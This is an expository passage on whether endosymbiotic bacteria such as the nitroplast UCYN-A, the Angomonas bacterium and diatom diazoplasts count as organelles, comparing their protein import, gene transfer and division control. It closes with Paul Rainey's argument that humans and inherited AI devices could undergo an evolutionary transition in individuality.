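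The genome of UCYN-A has about 1.4 million base pairs, compared with about 5 million in related free-living cyanobacteria. *Unstable Relationship Between Braarudosphaera bigelowii (= Chrysochromulina parkeae) and Its Nitrogen-Fixing Endosymbiont* (Suzuki, Kawachi and colleagues, 2021) reports 1,188 protein-coding genes in one alga's UCYN-A, about 300 more than the chromatophore has. UCYN-A has lost the ability to fix carbon, along with photosystem II, the part of the photosynthetic machinery that splits water and releases oxygen. It has kept photosystem I, which may supply electrons for fixing nitrogen, and a complete set of genes for nitrogenase, the enzyme that fixes nitrogen. Oxygen disables nitrogenase, so losing photosystem II may have made it easier for UCYN-A to fix nitrogen in daylight. Researchers who followed labelled atoms through the cells found that nitrogen passes quickly to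 the alga and carbon compounds pass back.

### What a constant size ratio shows

Species of the alga and its relatives differ in size, and so do their cyanobacteria. In March 2024, Cornejo-Castillo and colleagues reported in *Metabolic trade-offs constrain the cell size ratio in a nitrogen-fixing symbiosis* that the ratio of host size to cyanobacterium size is very similar across lineages. In a small pair, the host might be 1.4 micrometres across and UCYN-A 0.6. If both were spheres, UCYN-A would fill about 8% of the cell.

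They then modelled how the partners acquire and trade resources. A UCYN-A that is too small for its host provides too little nitrogen, while one that is too large needs more carbon than the host can spare. In the model, the two grow fastest together at the observed size ratio.

The model explains why natural selection would favour this ratio, but it doesn't show what keeps the cells close to it. The host might control UCYN-A's size, or the carbon supply might limit it without any special control. The model also doesn't require a protein to pass between the partners. Two cells that only exchanged nutrients and divided in step could have the same best ratio, so the result is good evidence of metabolic integration but little evidence of genetic integration. Cornejo-Castillo and colleagues were careful to write that UCYN-A functions in many regards like a "hypothetical" nitrogen-fixing organelle.

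### Division and protein import

Coale and colleagues supplied the other evidence a month later, using soft X-ray tomography, which produces three-dimensional images of whole cells. *Data from* (2024), the deposit that accompanies their paper, contains 46 image files of cells collected at four times of day or at different stages of division. Coale told the science journalist Buehler that the alga's organelles line up before the cell divides and then divide in a fixed order that includes UCYN-A. This is a high degree of cellular integration, but it would also be possible without protein import.

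The researchers looked for imported proteins by using mass spectrometry to compare isolated UCYN-A with whole cultures. A host protein that is more abundant in the isolated material probably belongs in UCYN-A. Sørensen and colleagues report more than 350 such proteins, and Coale estimated that about half of the proteins in UCYN-A are encoded in the host's genome.

As in *Paulinella*, a shared stretch of amino acids makes contamination unlikely for most of these proteins. In this case, 62% have a similar extension at the tail end. The mass spectrometer detected no fragments of this extension, so an enzyme probably removes it during import. The evidence is weaker for the other 38%, which may enter by another route or include some contaminants.

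A ribosome builds a protein from front to tail, so it makes this extension last. By the time the cell can recognise the protein as an import, most of it may already have folded. Sørensen and colleagues therefore suspect that the import route is very different from those of mitochondria and plastids, which take in unfolded chains. It also seems to differ from the chromatophore's route, where the signal is at the front. If so, hosts have found several ways to import proteins, and an organelle should not need anything like the TOC or TOM complex to count as one.

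How the proteins cross the membranes is still unknown. *Diel remodeling and cellular integration of the nitroplast*, a 2026 preprint by Li, Coale and colleagues, used electron microscopy of frozen cells to show two host-derived layers around the cyanobacterial envelope. During the day, when UCYN-A fixes nitrogen, gaps open in these layers and two kinds of vesicle gather nearby. The gaps could let the host control what reaches UCYN-A, but a protein would still have to cross the cyanobacterial envelope, which has four layers of its own.

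### The enzyme that UCYN-A no longer makes

One of the proteins UCYN-A imports from its host is an enzyme called Fmt. Bacteria usually begin a protein with a modified form of the amino acid methionine. Fmt modifies the methionine while it is attached to the small RNA molecule that carries it to the ribosome. UCYN-A has lost the *fmt* gene and apparently relies on the host's enzyme instead. Without that enzyme, UCYN-A could not modify methionine even if it had extra.

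This makes Fmt a good example of genetic integration, though it doesn't quite prove that UCYN-A would die without the import. Elhai describes the enzyme as nearly universal among bacteria and archaea, so a few may live without it. Blocking the import of Fmt would directly test whether UCYN-A could still multiply. Even if it could, living without any imports would also mean losing many other proteins that fill gaps in its metabolism.

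UCYN-A may do without some of its missing genes. The genome that Suzuki and colleagues sequenced lacks *recO*, which helps repair damaged DNA, and *xerD*, which helps separate joined copies of the chromosome. They found no RNA for bacterial versions of either gene in the alga.

### The search for transferred genes

Suzuki and colleagues sequenced the alga's RNA to look for genes from UCYN-A. They found 215 RNA sequences that closely resembled cyanobacterial genes and traced their origins with family trees. Nine of the sequences, encoding three kinds of enzyme, were clearly related to genes from cyanobacteria that are not close relatives of UCYN-A. The alga or its ancestors had apparently acquired these genes from other cyanobacteria by horizontal gene transfer. Two of the three kinds of enzyme work on bacterial walls, so they may still help the alga maintain UCYN-A.

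RNA reveals only active genes, and the set was incomplete, with complete versions of 81.5% of the genes on a standard list expected in eukaryotes. If transferred genes were just as easy to detect, the chance of missing any one of them would be about 18%, but the chance of missing all of any three would be less than 1%. Large-scale transfer would therefore have been hard to overlook, even with an incomplete set.

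The family trees are a bigger worry because most of the 215 candidates could not be placed with confidence, and a few could be UCYN-A genes that have changed too much to recognise. Suzuki and colleagues asked for the alga's nuclear genome to be sequenced, which would also reveal inactive copies.

A general shutdown of the genes that served UCYN-A is also unlikely to have hidden any transferred genes. The RNA came from algae that had lost UCYN-A and might have switched those genes off, but Coale and colleagues identified imported proteins by matching them to the same RNA sequences. The algae were evidently still transcribing many genes for proteins that normally go into UCYN-A.

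About 91 million years of living together have left no recognisable gene transfer, which is still odd. One possible reason is that each alga has only one UCYN-A. Doolittle's explanation for gene transfer relied on cells having many copies of an organelle, some of which break open and spill their DNA. If an alga's only UCYN-A broke open, its descendants would have none. The short period before cell division, when the alga has two, may be an exception. *Paulinella* normally has two chromatophores, so it can lose one and still pass on the other.

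### Which half of the 1985 criterion to keep

Cavalier-Smith and Lee's criterion required both gene transfer and the return of the genes' products. Biologists have found protein import in the nitroplast but no gene transfer, so either the nitroplast doesn't count as an organelle or the criterion has to drop gene transfer.

One reason to require gene transfer is that it mixes the two partners' genomes, which seems close to what people mean when they say that two organisms have become one. An alga that lost its plastids would still carry many genes from the cyanobacterium they descended from, whereas if every UCYN-A vanished, its host's nucleus might contain none of its genes. Some biologists have also proposed that large-scale transfer is a major way for a host to gain control of its endosymbiont. *Evolution of molecular communication in the permanent Azolla symbiosis*, a 2025 review, mentions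 this proposal and calls the nitroplast an "organelle-like structure" with no trace of such transfer.

But the nitroplast is evidence that a host can gain much control without gene transfer. Suppose someone sequenced the alga's nuclear genome and found that one of the 350 or so imported proteins was encoded by a gene that came from UCYN-A. Under the 1985 criterion, that gene would make UCYN-A an organelle, even if the cell would work in exactly the same way had the gene come from elsewhere. It is hard to see why the ancestry of one gene should matter so much.

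Gene transfer without import would be an even worse criterion, because the bacterium might still be able to live alone. A defender should therefore keep Nowack's stricter form of the import criterion and treat gene transfer as one way for a host to obtain the genes it needs.

The case of Fmt suggests another way. Mitochondria and plastids also use this enzyme to start their proteins, so the alga must already have been able to make it. A nuclear gene for Fmt would have needed only a suitable targeting signal to send the enzyme to UCYN-A as well. According to Coale, once import began, UCYN-A could lose its own genes for the same jobs, which agrees with Nowack's account. Coale suggests that hosts may domesticate their endosymbionts this way.

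Gene transfer may still affect how many genes an endosymbiont can lose. Without it, UCYN-A can lose an essential gene only if the nucleus already has a gene that does the same job or acquires one from another organism. Eukaryotes had no nitrogenase genes of their own, and UCYN-A has kept its full set. In *Paulinella*, where transfer did occur, genes for parts of photosystem I have moved to the nucleus. An endosymbiont might therefore become an organelle without gene transfer, but its genome might not be able to shrink as much as a mitochondrion's.

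Most reactions to the nitroplast have applied the import criterion. Caspari, who had studied how import evolved, told Buehler that it was "the smoking gun". *Living together*, a 2026 review, accepts the nitroplast as a true organelle, citing both import and coordinated division.

### Algae that lose their nitroplast

The alga can also live without UCYN-A, which is a more serious complication. One strain had UCYN-A when Suzuki and colleagues isolated it, but lost it in culture and kept growing. A second strain had none when the cultures began, and a third kept its UCYN-A for about a year. Suzuki and colleagues suggest that the alga can expel or digest UCYN-A, though probably not often.

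Sørensen and colleagues say this can happen when the culture contains nitrogen compounds, but the source of the nitrogen is uncertain. They found no RNA from the alga for taking up nitrate, or for using nitrate, urea or several other common nitrogen sources. They did find RNA for taking up ammonia. Yet the strains without UCYN-A grew in a medium containing no ammonia, with or without added nitrate. Other bacteria in the cultures, including relatives of nitrogen-fixing species, may have released ammonia, and the alga may also have eaten some of these bacteria.

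These losses are compatible with Nowack's criterion, which is about whether the endosymbiont can live without the host's proteins, not whether the host can live without the endosymbiont. Nobody had managed to culture UCYN-A on its own when Suzuki and colleagues wrote, and its loss from these algae is no reason to think it survived elsewhere. *Cryptosporidium* also lost its plastid after finding another source of what the plastid made, but that doesn't mean its ancestors' plastids were never organelles.

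The losses do show that the dependence is unequal. The alga mainly needs ammonia, which it can get from other organisms, while UCYN-A needs hundreds of specific proteins. On the graded view, this makes the partnership less integrated than that of a plant and its plastids, even if UCYN-A itself is as dependent as a plastid. Suzuki and colleagues went further and placed UCYN-A at a stage before organelles, partly because of the losses and partly because they had found no gene transfer. The imported proteins, which were reported later, greatly weaken the second reason.

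For Gruber, it matters whether these losses also happen at sea. If algae without UCYN-A formed lasting populations, the number of hosts could rise without a matching rise in nitroplasts. The strain that lacked UCYN-A at the start may have lost it only after collection. The first description of this stage of the alga doesn't mention UCYN-A either, but it could have gone unnoticed. In most of the open ocean, where nitrogen is scarce, an alga that lost its own supply would probably do badly.

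Evidence from UCYN-A's own descent supports Gruber's criterion better. Cornejo-Castillo and colleagues (2016), in *Cyanobacterial symbionts diverged in the late Cretaceous*, found that two of its main lineages, UCYN-A1 and UCYN-A2, live in different hosts and separated before the dinosaurs died out. One would expect this if hosts and endosymbionts had split into new species together, but a match between two pairs is a weak test, as it was for the chromatophore.

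The name "nitroplast" may not apply to every UCYN-A lineage, because the evidence for an organelle comes from UCYN-A2. *Metagenomics reveals the genetic diversity between sublineages of UCYN-A* lists up to eight proposed lineages. *Comparative Genomics Insights Into the Evolutionary Disparities*, a 2025 comparison of seven genomes, found that the DNA of UCYN-A1 and UCYN-A2 is less than 85% identical. They share most of their genes, so UCYN-A1 may well import proteins too. If its host's proteins have the same extension at the tail, import probably began before the two lineages separated. If they have no such extension, UCYN-A2 may have become an organelle much more recently than its 91 million years with the alga would suggest.

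## Whether a few imported proteins or control of division are enough

The chromatophore and the nitroplast each import hundreds of host proteins and divide in step with their hosts. In several other partnerships, biologists have found only a handful of host proteins in or on the endosymbiont, even where the partners divide together just as strictly. These cases are a good test of how much each trait should count, because traits that occur together in mitochondria and plastids occur separately in them.

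### A bacterium that cannot finish dividing

*Angomonas deanei* is a single-celled, flagellated organism that lives in insects such as mosquitoes and blowflies. It is a trypanosomatid, a relative of the parasite that causes sleeping sickness. Each cell contains one bacterium, *Kinetoplastibacterium crithidii*, which provides haem, essential amino acids and some of the ingredients of DNA. The partnership began 40 to 120 million years ago, so it could be about as old as *Paulinella*'s. The bacterium's genome has shrunk to about 800,000 base pairs and lacks most of the genes that bacteria need to divide.

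Every daughter cell receives exactly one bacterium. *The Bacterium Endosymbiont of Crithidia deanei Undergoes Coordinated Division*, a 2010 microscopy study that used an older name for the host, found that the bacterium divides early and the nucleus last, just before the cell splits.

Sørensen and colleagues recount how researchers later looked for host proteins that might be involved. The researchers isolated the bacteria, identified host proteins in the samples and attached fluorescent tags to them to see where they went in the cell. Seven went to the bacterium, and the researchers called them ETPs, for "endosymbiont-targeted proteins". ETP1 and ETP5 spread over the bacterium's envelope, ETP3 and ETP8 may get inside, and ETP2, ETP7 and ETP9 gather where it divides.

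ETP9 belongs to the dynamin-like proteins, which can form a ring around a membrane and squeeze it. Eukaryotic cells also use them to divide mitochondria and plastids, and the ETP9 gene probably arose as a duplicate of one that the host already used on its mitochondrion. When researchers reduced the amount of ETP9, the bacteria grew into long filaments. Nobody has managed to delete both copies of the ETP9 gene.

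In *Host-encoded ETP2 is involved in recruiting the dynamin-like protein ETP9*, Maurya, Cadena and colleagues (2025) disrupted both copies of the gene for ETP2, a protein with no known relatives outside *Angomonas* and a closely related genus. Of the 425 resulting cells they examined, about 32% contained filamentous bacteria and were badly misshapen, with extra flagella. Another 20% had lost the bacterium. In 3%, the host had almost finished dividing, but an undivided bacterium still joined the two halves. The other 45% looked normal.

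Losing ETP2 produces the filaments, which then deform the host. When the researchers disrupted the gene in a strain of *Angomonas* that has no bacterium, the cells kept their usual shape, so losing ETP2 doesn't deform the host directly. They also blocked the production of tubulin, which the host needs for its own division. Bacteria piled up in the stalled cells, but each had divided completely, so stalled host division doesn't explain the filaments.

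The researchers then blocked one protein at a time and watched the others. ETP9 formed scattered clumps instead of a ring when ETP2 was missing, but ETP2 still formed rings without ETP9. ETP2 therefore helps bring ETP9 to the division site, though nobody knows what brings ETP2 there. The bacterium's own FtsZ, a protein that marks where most bacteria will divide, still gathered at several points along the filaments. The bacterium can apparently begin to divide by itself but needs the host to finish.

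It is unclear why nearly half of the mutant cells looked normal. They still had a fragment of the ETP2 gene, which might produce a partly working protein, or ETP9 may sometimes reach the division site on its own.

### A wider search in the same cell

*Subcellular proteomics reveals a blueprint for endosymbiont integration in trypanosomatid Angomonas deanei*, published in 2026, describes a broader search for host proteins. The researchers broke the cells open with pressurised nitrogen, spun the contents at increasing speeds and measured how much of each protein settled at each speed. Proteins from the same part of the cell tend to settle together. Of the 5,796 proteins they could follow, 430 settled like the bacterium's own, and the host's nucleus encodes 11 of these. Four were already known ETPs. The researchers tagged a fifth, ETP10, and found it only at the bacterium. The other six are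 candidates that still need to be checked this way.

Eleven is probably an undercount. The analysis covered only about half of the host's predicted proteins and recovered just four of the seven known ETPs. There was too little data on ETP7 and ETP8 to include them. ETP9 was detected, but it did not settle with the bacterium because it joins the bacterium only during division and otherwise stays in the cytosol. If the search missed unknown ETPs at the same rate, the true number would be about 19. This estimate is crude, and some of the six candidates may be false, but it is far below the hundreds of host proteins in the chromatophore.

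*Angomonas* also has one known case of endosymbiotic gene transfer. The gene encodes an enzyme that makes the amino acid proline. The enzyme goes to the glycosomes, compartments where trypanosomatids break down sugar, rather than back to the bacterium. The bacterium has lost the gene and cannot make proline, but it probably gets it from glycosomes that lie right against it.

This avoids the import problem that Cavalier-Smith and Lee thought came with every transferred gene. The protein can stay outside the bacterium if its product is small enough to enter as a nutrient.

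The bacterium seems to rely on its host for other partly processed nutrients too. It lacks the first three enzymes for breaking down glucose but still makes later ones, so the researchers infer that it receives a sugar that the glycosomes have already taken through the early steps. Its metabolism is therefore highly integrated with the host's, but its genetic integration looks modest compared with the chromatophore's.

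### Six proteins in a diatom's endosymbiont

Diatoms of the genus *Epithemia* contain nitrogen-fixing endosymbionts called spheroid bodies, or diazoplasts. These descend from the same group of cyanobacteria as the nitroplast, but they are younger (12 to 35 million years) and have larger genomes (2.5 to 3 million base pairs). A diatom usually has one to 16 of them, depending on its species and cell size.

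Diazoplasts can no longer photosynthesize. *The endosymbiont of Epithemia clementina is specialized for nitrogen fixation* reports that they exchange fixed nitrogen for carbon from the host and fix nitrogen both day and night. When researchers blocked the diatom's photosynthesis, daytime nitrogen fixation stopped. Diatoms pass on their diazoplasts both when they divide and when they reproduce sexually. In *Overlooked and widespread pennate diatom-diazotroph symbioses in the sea*, the genes of marine diazoplasts grouped by host species, as expected if diazoplasts rarely moved between hosts.

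By most measures other than protein import, the diazoplast looks well on the way to becoming an organelle. But *Genomes of nitrogen-fixing eukaryotes reveal an alternate path for organellogenesis* (Frail, Steele-Ogus and colleagues, 2025) reports very little genetic integration. The nucleus of *E. clementina* contains pieces of diazoplast DNA, but they are broken and rearranged and do nothing, and the researchers detected none in the nucleus of *E. pelagica*. Using mass spectrometry, they found just six host proteins concentrated in the diazoplasts of *E. clementina*, and nobody knows what those proteins do.

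It isn't certain that even these six proteins get inside the diazoplast. The diazoplast sits within a membrane made by the host, and this membrane comes off when researchers isolate the diazoplast. Proteins that remain must have crossed the membrane, but they could still be attached to the outside of the diazoplast.

The count of six may also be too low, because the analysis detected only 6.5% of the proteins that the diatom's nucleus is predicted to encode. If each imported protein had a 6.5% chance of being detected, six detections would suggest about 90 imported proteins. At that rate, if the diazoplast imported 350, roughly the number detected in the nitroplast, the analysis should have detected about 23.

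That calculation is too simple, because abundant proteins are easier to detect than rare ones, and a protein concentrated in the diazoplast should be easier to find there than one from elsewhere in the cell. Sørensen and colleagues make a better comparison, with studies of the chromatophore and the nitroplast that detected about the same share of the endosymbiont's own proteins and found hundreds from the host. Import on that scale is therefore unlikely in *Epithemia*. But a few dozen more imported proteins could easily have escaped detection, and so could a single indispensable one, which would be enough to meet Nowack's criterion.

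A survey that misses most proteins can show that two endosymbionts differ greatly in how much they import, but it can't show that either one is independent. Elhai found fuller gene sets in diatom endosymbionts, which is better evidence that these endosymbionts depend much less on host proteins than the nitroplast does.

Frail and colleagues conclude that an endosymbiont can work as a permanent compartment for millions of years without much genetic integration. *Epithemia* supports this for up to 35 million years, but its diazoplast is much younger than the chromatophore and may not have had time to start importing proteins on a large scale. Lack of time is a less likely explanation in *Angomonas*, whose bacterium may have had about as long as the chromatophore and still seems to receive few proteins.

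### Single proteins in insects

Many insects keep their endosymbionts in special cells called bacteriocytes. Researchers have mostly found evidence of protein import in insects by testing one promising protein at a time, usually with antibodies that show where it is.

The best-known case is the pea aphid. Its genome contains 12 genes that came from bacteria other than its endosymbiont *Buchnera*, and seven of them are especially active in the bacteriocytes. Antibody labeling showed that the protein made from one of these genes, RlpA4, is inside *Buchnera* cells. A targeting signal of 23 amino acids probably takes the protein across the host membrane around the bacterium, but its function and how it crosses the bacterium's own membranes are unknown.

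A separate mass spectrometry study found no host proteins reliably enriched in *Buchnera*, but it detected only 1,940 of the aphid's 34,616 predicted proteins. The two results are compatible and together suggest that *Buchnera* receives at least one host protein but probably not hundreds. They also show why a survey that found no imported proteins in *Epithemia* would be only weak evidence that there are none.

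In weevils, the job of the imported proteins is known. The bacterium *Nardonella* has lived in weevils for more than 100 million years and has only about 200 genes. It now does almost nothing for its host except make tyrosine, an amino acid that weevils need to build their hard outer covering, and it has lost the gene for the last step. In the black hard weevil, two host enzymes can do that step, and suppressing their genes showed that the weevil needs them to make tyrosine. In the red palm weevil, antibodies located the matching enzymes inside *Nardonella*. Sørensen and colleagues would like further experiments to confirm that the enzymes enter the bacterium.

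About 20 million years ago, the ancestors of cereal weevils replaced *Nardonella* with another bacterium, *Sodalis pierantonius*, which has a genome of 4.5 million base pairs. Weevils send an antimicrobial peptide, ColA, into this recent endosymbiont. Suppressing the gene for ColA showed that the peptide helps regulate how *Sodalis* grows and where it lives in the insect. When researchers gave ColA to *E. coli*, the bacteria became giant and accumulated extra copies of their genome, much as *Sodalis* does in weevils.

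The antibodies against ColA also bound to *Nardonella* from the red palm weevil. If they were detecting the same peptide, weevils were probably using ColA on *Nardonella*, their old endosymbiont, before they acquired *Sodalis*. Antibodies can bind to the wrong protein, so this needs checking. Still, ColA has similar effects on *E. coli* and *Sodalis*, so those effects do not depend on a long shared history between weevils and either bacterium.

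The mealybug has the most complicated arrangement, with *Moranella* living inside *Tremblaya*. Neither bacterium has the genes for the early steps of building a peptidoglycan wall, but the mealybug has such genes, which its ancestors acquired from other bacteria. Researchers used a labelled ingredient of the wall and found a wall around *Moranella* but none around *Tremblaya*. They then used antibodies to locate MurF, one of the mealybug's wall-building enzymes, and found it mostly inside *Moranella*.

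MurF has to cross five membranes to get there. Sørensen and colleagues think such an elaborate route probably also carries other host proteins. That is plausible, since the mealybug makes other enzymes for the same pathway, but so far the evidence comes from only one protein.

### Why a tiny genome is not enough

*Tremblaya* and *Nardonella* have genomes within the size range of organelles, but Muller's ratchet and a steady supply of nutrients can shrink a genome without any protein import. Ball and colleagues point out that the same conditions have produced other features that insect endosymbionts share with mitochondria, such as changes to the genetic code.

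An endosymbiont's genome can also be small because its function is simple. Ball and colleagues note that respiration and photosynthesis require far more genes than making a few amino acids. *Nardonella* needs few genes partly because it makes so little. *Tremblaya* depends partly on *Moranella*, which makes enzymes for steps that *Tremblaya* cannot carry out. A mitochondrion does far more with few genes of its own because it can rely on those in the nucleus.

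Genome size also fails to predict how many host proteins researchers have found:

| Endosymbiont or organelle | Genome, in millions of base pairs | Host proteins found in or on it |
|---|---|---|
| *Tremblaya* | 0.14 | None confirmed |
| *Nardonella* | 0.20–0.23 | Two enzymes |
| *Moranella* | 0.54 | One |
| *Buchnera* | 0.64 | One |
| *Angomonas* bacterium | 0.8 | Eight confirmed |
| Chromatophore | 1.0 | Hundreds |
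| Nitroplast | 1.4 | More than 350 |
| *Epithemia* diazoplast | 2.5–3.0 | Six |
| *Sodalis* | 4.5 | One peptide |

The two with hundreds of imported proteins are in the middle of the table. This could partly reflect how much each has been studied, because nobody has thoroughly surveyed most of the smallest endosymbionts. *Tremblaya* has lost every gene for building its own envelope, so it must get help building one from elsewhere. A tiny genome is therefore a good reason to look for imported proteins, but it doesn't show that they exist.

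### Proteins that control and proteins that replace

Some of the host proteins in these cases, such as ColA, control what the endosymbiont does. Others, such as the weevil's tyrosine enzymes, do a job for which the endosymbiont has lost the gene. One way to tell which kind a protein is would be to remove it. Without a controlling protein, the bacterium should grow or move in ways it previously could not, whereas without a protein that makes up for a lost gene, it should stop doing something it did before.

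The test is imperfect because a host could also control a bacterium by sending a signal that the bacterium needs before dividing. Removing the signal would stop division even if the bacterium had all the genes for it. The genome can help to distinguish the two cases. *Sodalis*, which ColA seems to restrain, still has a large genome. The *Angomonas* bacterium has lost most of its division genes, so the ETP9 ring probably does work that the bacterium once did for itself.

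For division, though, a replacement also gives the host control. If only the host can finish dividing the bacterium, the host can set the timing through when it makes the ring or where it puts it. Maurya and colleagues describe this as nuclear control over the endosymbiont's division. Nobody knows whether the ring began as a repair for a lost function or as a control that then made the bacterium's own division genes unnecessary, but the description fits either way.

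Control alone is a poor criterion for an organelle, because a host can control a bacterium that still has everything it needs to live elsewhere. Legumes do this with rhizobia, and ColA seems able to affect even bacteria that have no history with weevils.

Replacement is better evidence of integration, but its strength depends on what the host protein replaces. The weevil's enzymes complete the production of tyrosine, which the weevil needs. *Nardonella* also needs tyrosine for its own proteins, but the host could supply it as a nutrient, so the enzymes do not show that *Nardonella* depends on imported proteins to survive. The evidence from *Moranella* is somewhat stronger because the wall is part of its own structure, but the host might in principle make the wall's ingredients outside *Moranella* and send them in.

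A nutrient cannot divide a bacterium, so if the *Angomonas* bacterium really cannot divide without ETP9, it meets the main condition in Nowack's definition. But ETP9 appears to work from outside the bacterium, like the dynamin-like proteins that divide plastids, so it would replace an essential function without being imported.

If import matters because it creates dependence, a surface protein that the bacterium needs just as badly should count too, though a defender of the import criterion could still require import and rule the bacterium out. ETP7 may also get at least partway in, since it resembles enzymes that cut the bacterial wall and would have to cross the outer membrane to reach the wall.

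Host control of division may still not be enough to make a bacterium an organelle, because the bacterium may be able to do nearly everything else for itself, whereas a chloroplast depends on its host for most of its proteins. Maurya and colleagues call the *Angomonas* partnership a new intermediate between endosymbiont and organelle. That seems a reasonable description of how far integration has gone, even if one thinks that an indispensable division protein is enough to make the bacterium an organelle.

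Importing useful proteins is not enough either if the partners do not stay together. Osaka Metropolitan University reports that *Rapaza viridis*, a single-celled organism that steals chloroplasts from its prey, makes proteins that work inside them. When researchers disrupted the genes for these proteins, the stolen chloroplasts worked less well. But the chloroplasts became organelles in the ancestors of the prey, and *Rapaza* has to keep stealing them, so its proteins have not made them a permanent part of its cell.

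### How the cases score

The table below compares the cases on five traits. "Not established" means that the evidence discussed here does not settle the matter.

| Case | Protein import | Gene transfer to the nucleus | Control of division | Vertical transmission | Whether hosts can lose or replace it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mitochondria | Most of their proteins | Extensive | Host proteins take part | Yes | Very rarely; oxymonads lost theirs |
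| *Paulinella* chromatophore | Hundreds of proteins | About 60 genes | In step with the host; mechanism unclear | Yes | No known case |
| Nitroplast | More than 350 proteins | None found | In step with the host | Yes | Some cultures lose it |
| *Angomonas* bacterium | A few proteins, some only on the surface | One gene; its product goes elsewhere | Host proteins needed to finish | Yes | One strain can live without it |
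| *Epithemia* diazoplast | Six candidates; entry unproven | Broken fragments in one species | Number per cell seems controlled | Yes | Some cultures lose it |
| *Buchnera* in aphids | RlpA4 | None that works | Not established | Yes | A few aphids lack it |
| *Nardonella* in weevils | Two enzymes | Not established | Not established | Yes | Cereal weevils replaced it |
| *Sodalis* in cereal weevils | ColA | Not established | ColA restrains growth | Yes | It is itself a replacement |
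| *Moranella* in mealybugs | MurF | Not established | Not established | Yes | Related mealybugs have other bacteria in its place |

Only mitochondria and the chromatophore meet Cavalier-Smith and Lee's criterion. *Angomonas* comes close, with one transferred gene and several host proteins at the bacterium, but none of those proteins comes from the transferred gene. These two and the nitroplast meet Nowack's criterion, and the *Angomonas* bacterium would too if a protein acting from outside can count. *Sodalis* fails because ColA does not replace anything it has lost, and *Epithemia* fails on present evidence. *Buchnera*, *Nardonella* and *Moranella* are undecided because no one has shown whether they need a host protein for a job that nutrients could not do. Sørensen and colleagues, however, think that some insect endosymbionts have already become genetically integrated.

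On the graded view, none of these cases needs a yes-or-no answer, but some can still be ranked by how integrated they are. The *Angomonas* bacterium is more integrated than the diazoplast on both genetic and cellular measures. It has a smaller genome and more confirmed host proteins, and its host maintains exactly one per cell. It is harder to compare with *Buchnera*, which has a somewhat smaller genome but no known host machinery for dividing it. Their ranking depends on whether gene loss or control of division should count for more.

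Gruber's criterion puts more weight on the last two columns. *Buchnera* does well on descent, but the risk of replacement counts against it. The diazoplast also seems to descend with its hosts, but *The genome sequences of the marine diatom Epithemia pelagica strain UHM3201* reports that diatom cultures can lose their diazoplasts after long growth in nitrogen-rich medium. As with the nitroplast, Gruber's criterion depends on whether diatoms without diazoplasts form lasting populations in nature.

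*Angomonas* fits this criterion less well than its strict division would suggest. *Subcellular proteomics reveals a blueprint for endosymbiont integration in trypanosomatid Angomonas deanei* cites a 2021 paper by Skalický and colleagues on endosymbionts repeatedly moving between *Angomonas* species and replacing the ones already there. A bacterium that cannot finish dividing alone can apparently still change hosts if the new host has similar division proteins. A close relative could provide these, since ETP9 occurs throughout the group. The bacterium may therefore meet Nowack's criterion but fail Gruber's.

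## Whether humans and AI could form a new evolutionary individual

When a bacterium and its host became a eukaryotic cell, natural selection had a new kind of unit to act on. Biologists call this an evolutionary transition in individuality. Organisms that once reproduced separately become components of a larger individual and then reproduce only as part of it. Paul Rainey of the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology in Plön, Germany, has argued in a series of papers that people and AI could go through such a transition.

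Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, distinguishes fraternal transitions, in which relatives join together, from egalitarian ones, in which unrelated partners do. Single cells formed many-celled bodies through fraternal transitions, while mitochondria originated through an egalitarian one. The main difficulty in a fraternal transition is how the group comes to reproduce. The partners in an egalitarian transition can already reproduce, and the difficulty is how they come to do it together.

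### How outside rules can make a group evolve

Explanations of these transitions can easily become circular. Reproduction is a complicated trait, and biologists usually explain complicated traits by natural selection. But selection can act on groups only if they already reproduce.

Rainey's solution, called ecological scaffolding, is that the surroundings can supply what the group lacks. Rainey's example is an imaginary pond where bacteria have used up most of the oxygen. Plenty remains at the surface, but the bacteria can stay there only by clinging to reeds. One cell settles on each reed and grows into a mat, which eventually gets too heavy and dies. A cell from another mat then drifts over and starts a new one on the empty reed.

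The gaps between reeds keep the mats separate. The drifting cell lets a mat have offspring, which resemble their parent because each grows from a single one of its cells. Selection can therefore act on mats even though the cells have evolved no trait for living in groups. Fast-growing cells that build short-lived mats should lose out to slower-growing cells that make more of the glue that holds a mat together. Eventually the mats might evolve their own life cycle, with some cells specialised for dispersal, and no longer need the reeds. Godfrey-Smith's scaffolded reproducers, such as viruses, also rely on outside help, but a virus never has to evolve the ability to reproduce without it.

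### Red and green bacteria

Dave Rogers and Ellen McConnell did the experiment that Rainey uses to illustrate scaffolding between different partners. They used two strains of the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* that were identical except that one made a red fluorescent protein and the other a green one, so an evenly mixed community looked yellow. They put equal numbers of both strains into each of 60 wells on a plastic plate.

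Every 48 hours, the researchers chose 30 of the 60 communities. They took two samples of about 100 cells from each and put each sample in a fresh well. Each chosen community thus had two offspring, and the other 30 died out. In one version of the experiment, the researchers chose the communities closest to an even mixture, while in the control they chose at random. Both versions ran for 35 rounds, or 70 days.

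In the control, green cells took over every community because they grew faster than red ones. Chance alone is unlikely to explain this, because a sample of 100 cells from an even mixture is typically off by about five percentage points, and errors of that size would rarely eliminate a colour within 35 rounds. When the researchers selected for yellow, both colours survived.

The experiment shows that outside rules can preserve a group's trait even when selection among its members works against it. It doesn't show that the communities had become individuals, because choosing the yellowest ones each round could keep them yellow even if no cell had evolved. Rainey expects continued selection to favour cells whose interactions keep the mixture even. In mathematical models, such interactions evolve and keep working after the outside selection stops. A laboratory experiment could test this by no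 longer choosing communities by colour and checking whether they stay yellow.

The experiment is much weaker evidence about people. The researchers chose the trait, decided which communities would reproduce and discarded half of them every two days. No government or market has that much control over who has children, and 35 human generations would take about a thousand years. People can also understand the rules imposed on them and resist. The experiment supports a general point about selection, but it cannot show whether a society would ever impose suitable rules or keep them long enough.

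### From societies to inherited devices

Rainey doubts that human societies could become individuals as beehives have. A government could in principle assign people to groups, forbid them to move or have children with outsiders, and split each group that met some target while the others died out. But each group would contain many genetically different people, so a daughter group need not resemble its parent. Individuals would also gain by breaking rules that disadvantaged them, so the government would have to enforce those rules indefinitely. Rainey thinks groups could escape this problem only if they evolved something like a queen bee, a prospect he calls infinitely remote and horrific.

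Rainey thinks a person with an AI device is a much easier case. People already reproduce and resemble their parents, and the device doesn't need to enter their genes. A law could require everyone to have a device and parents to copy the contents of theirs to their children's. Children would then inherit algorithms adapted to their parents, along with their parents' genes. If some combinations of person and device led to more surviving children, selection would act on the combination. The device would depend on people from the start, and Rainey expects selection to make people depend on the device too.

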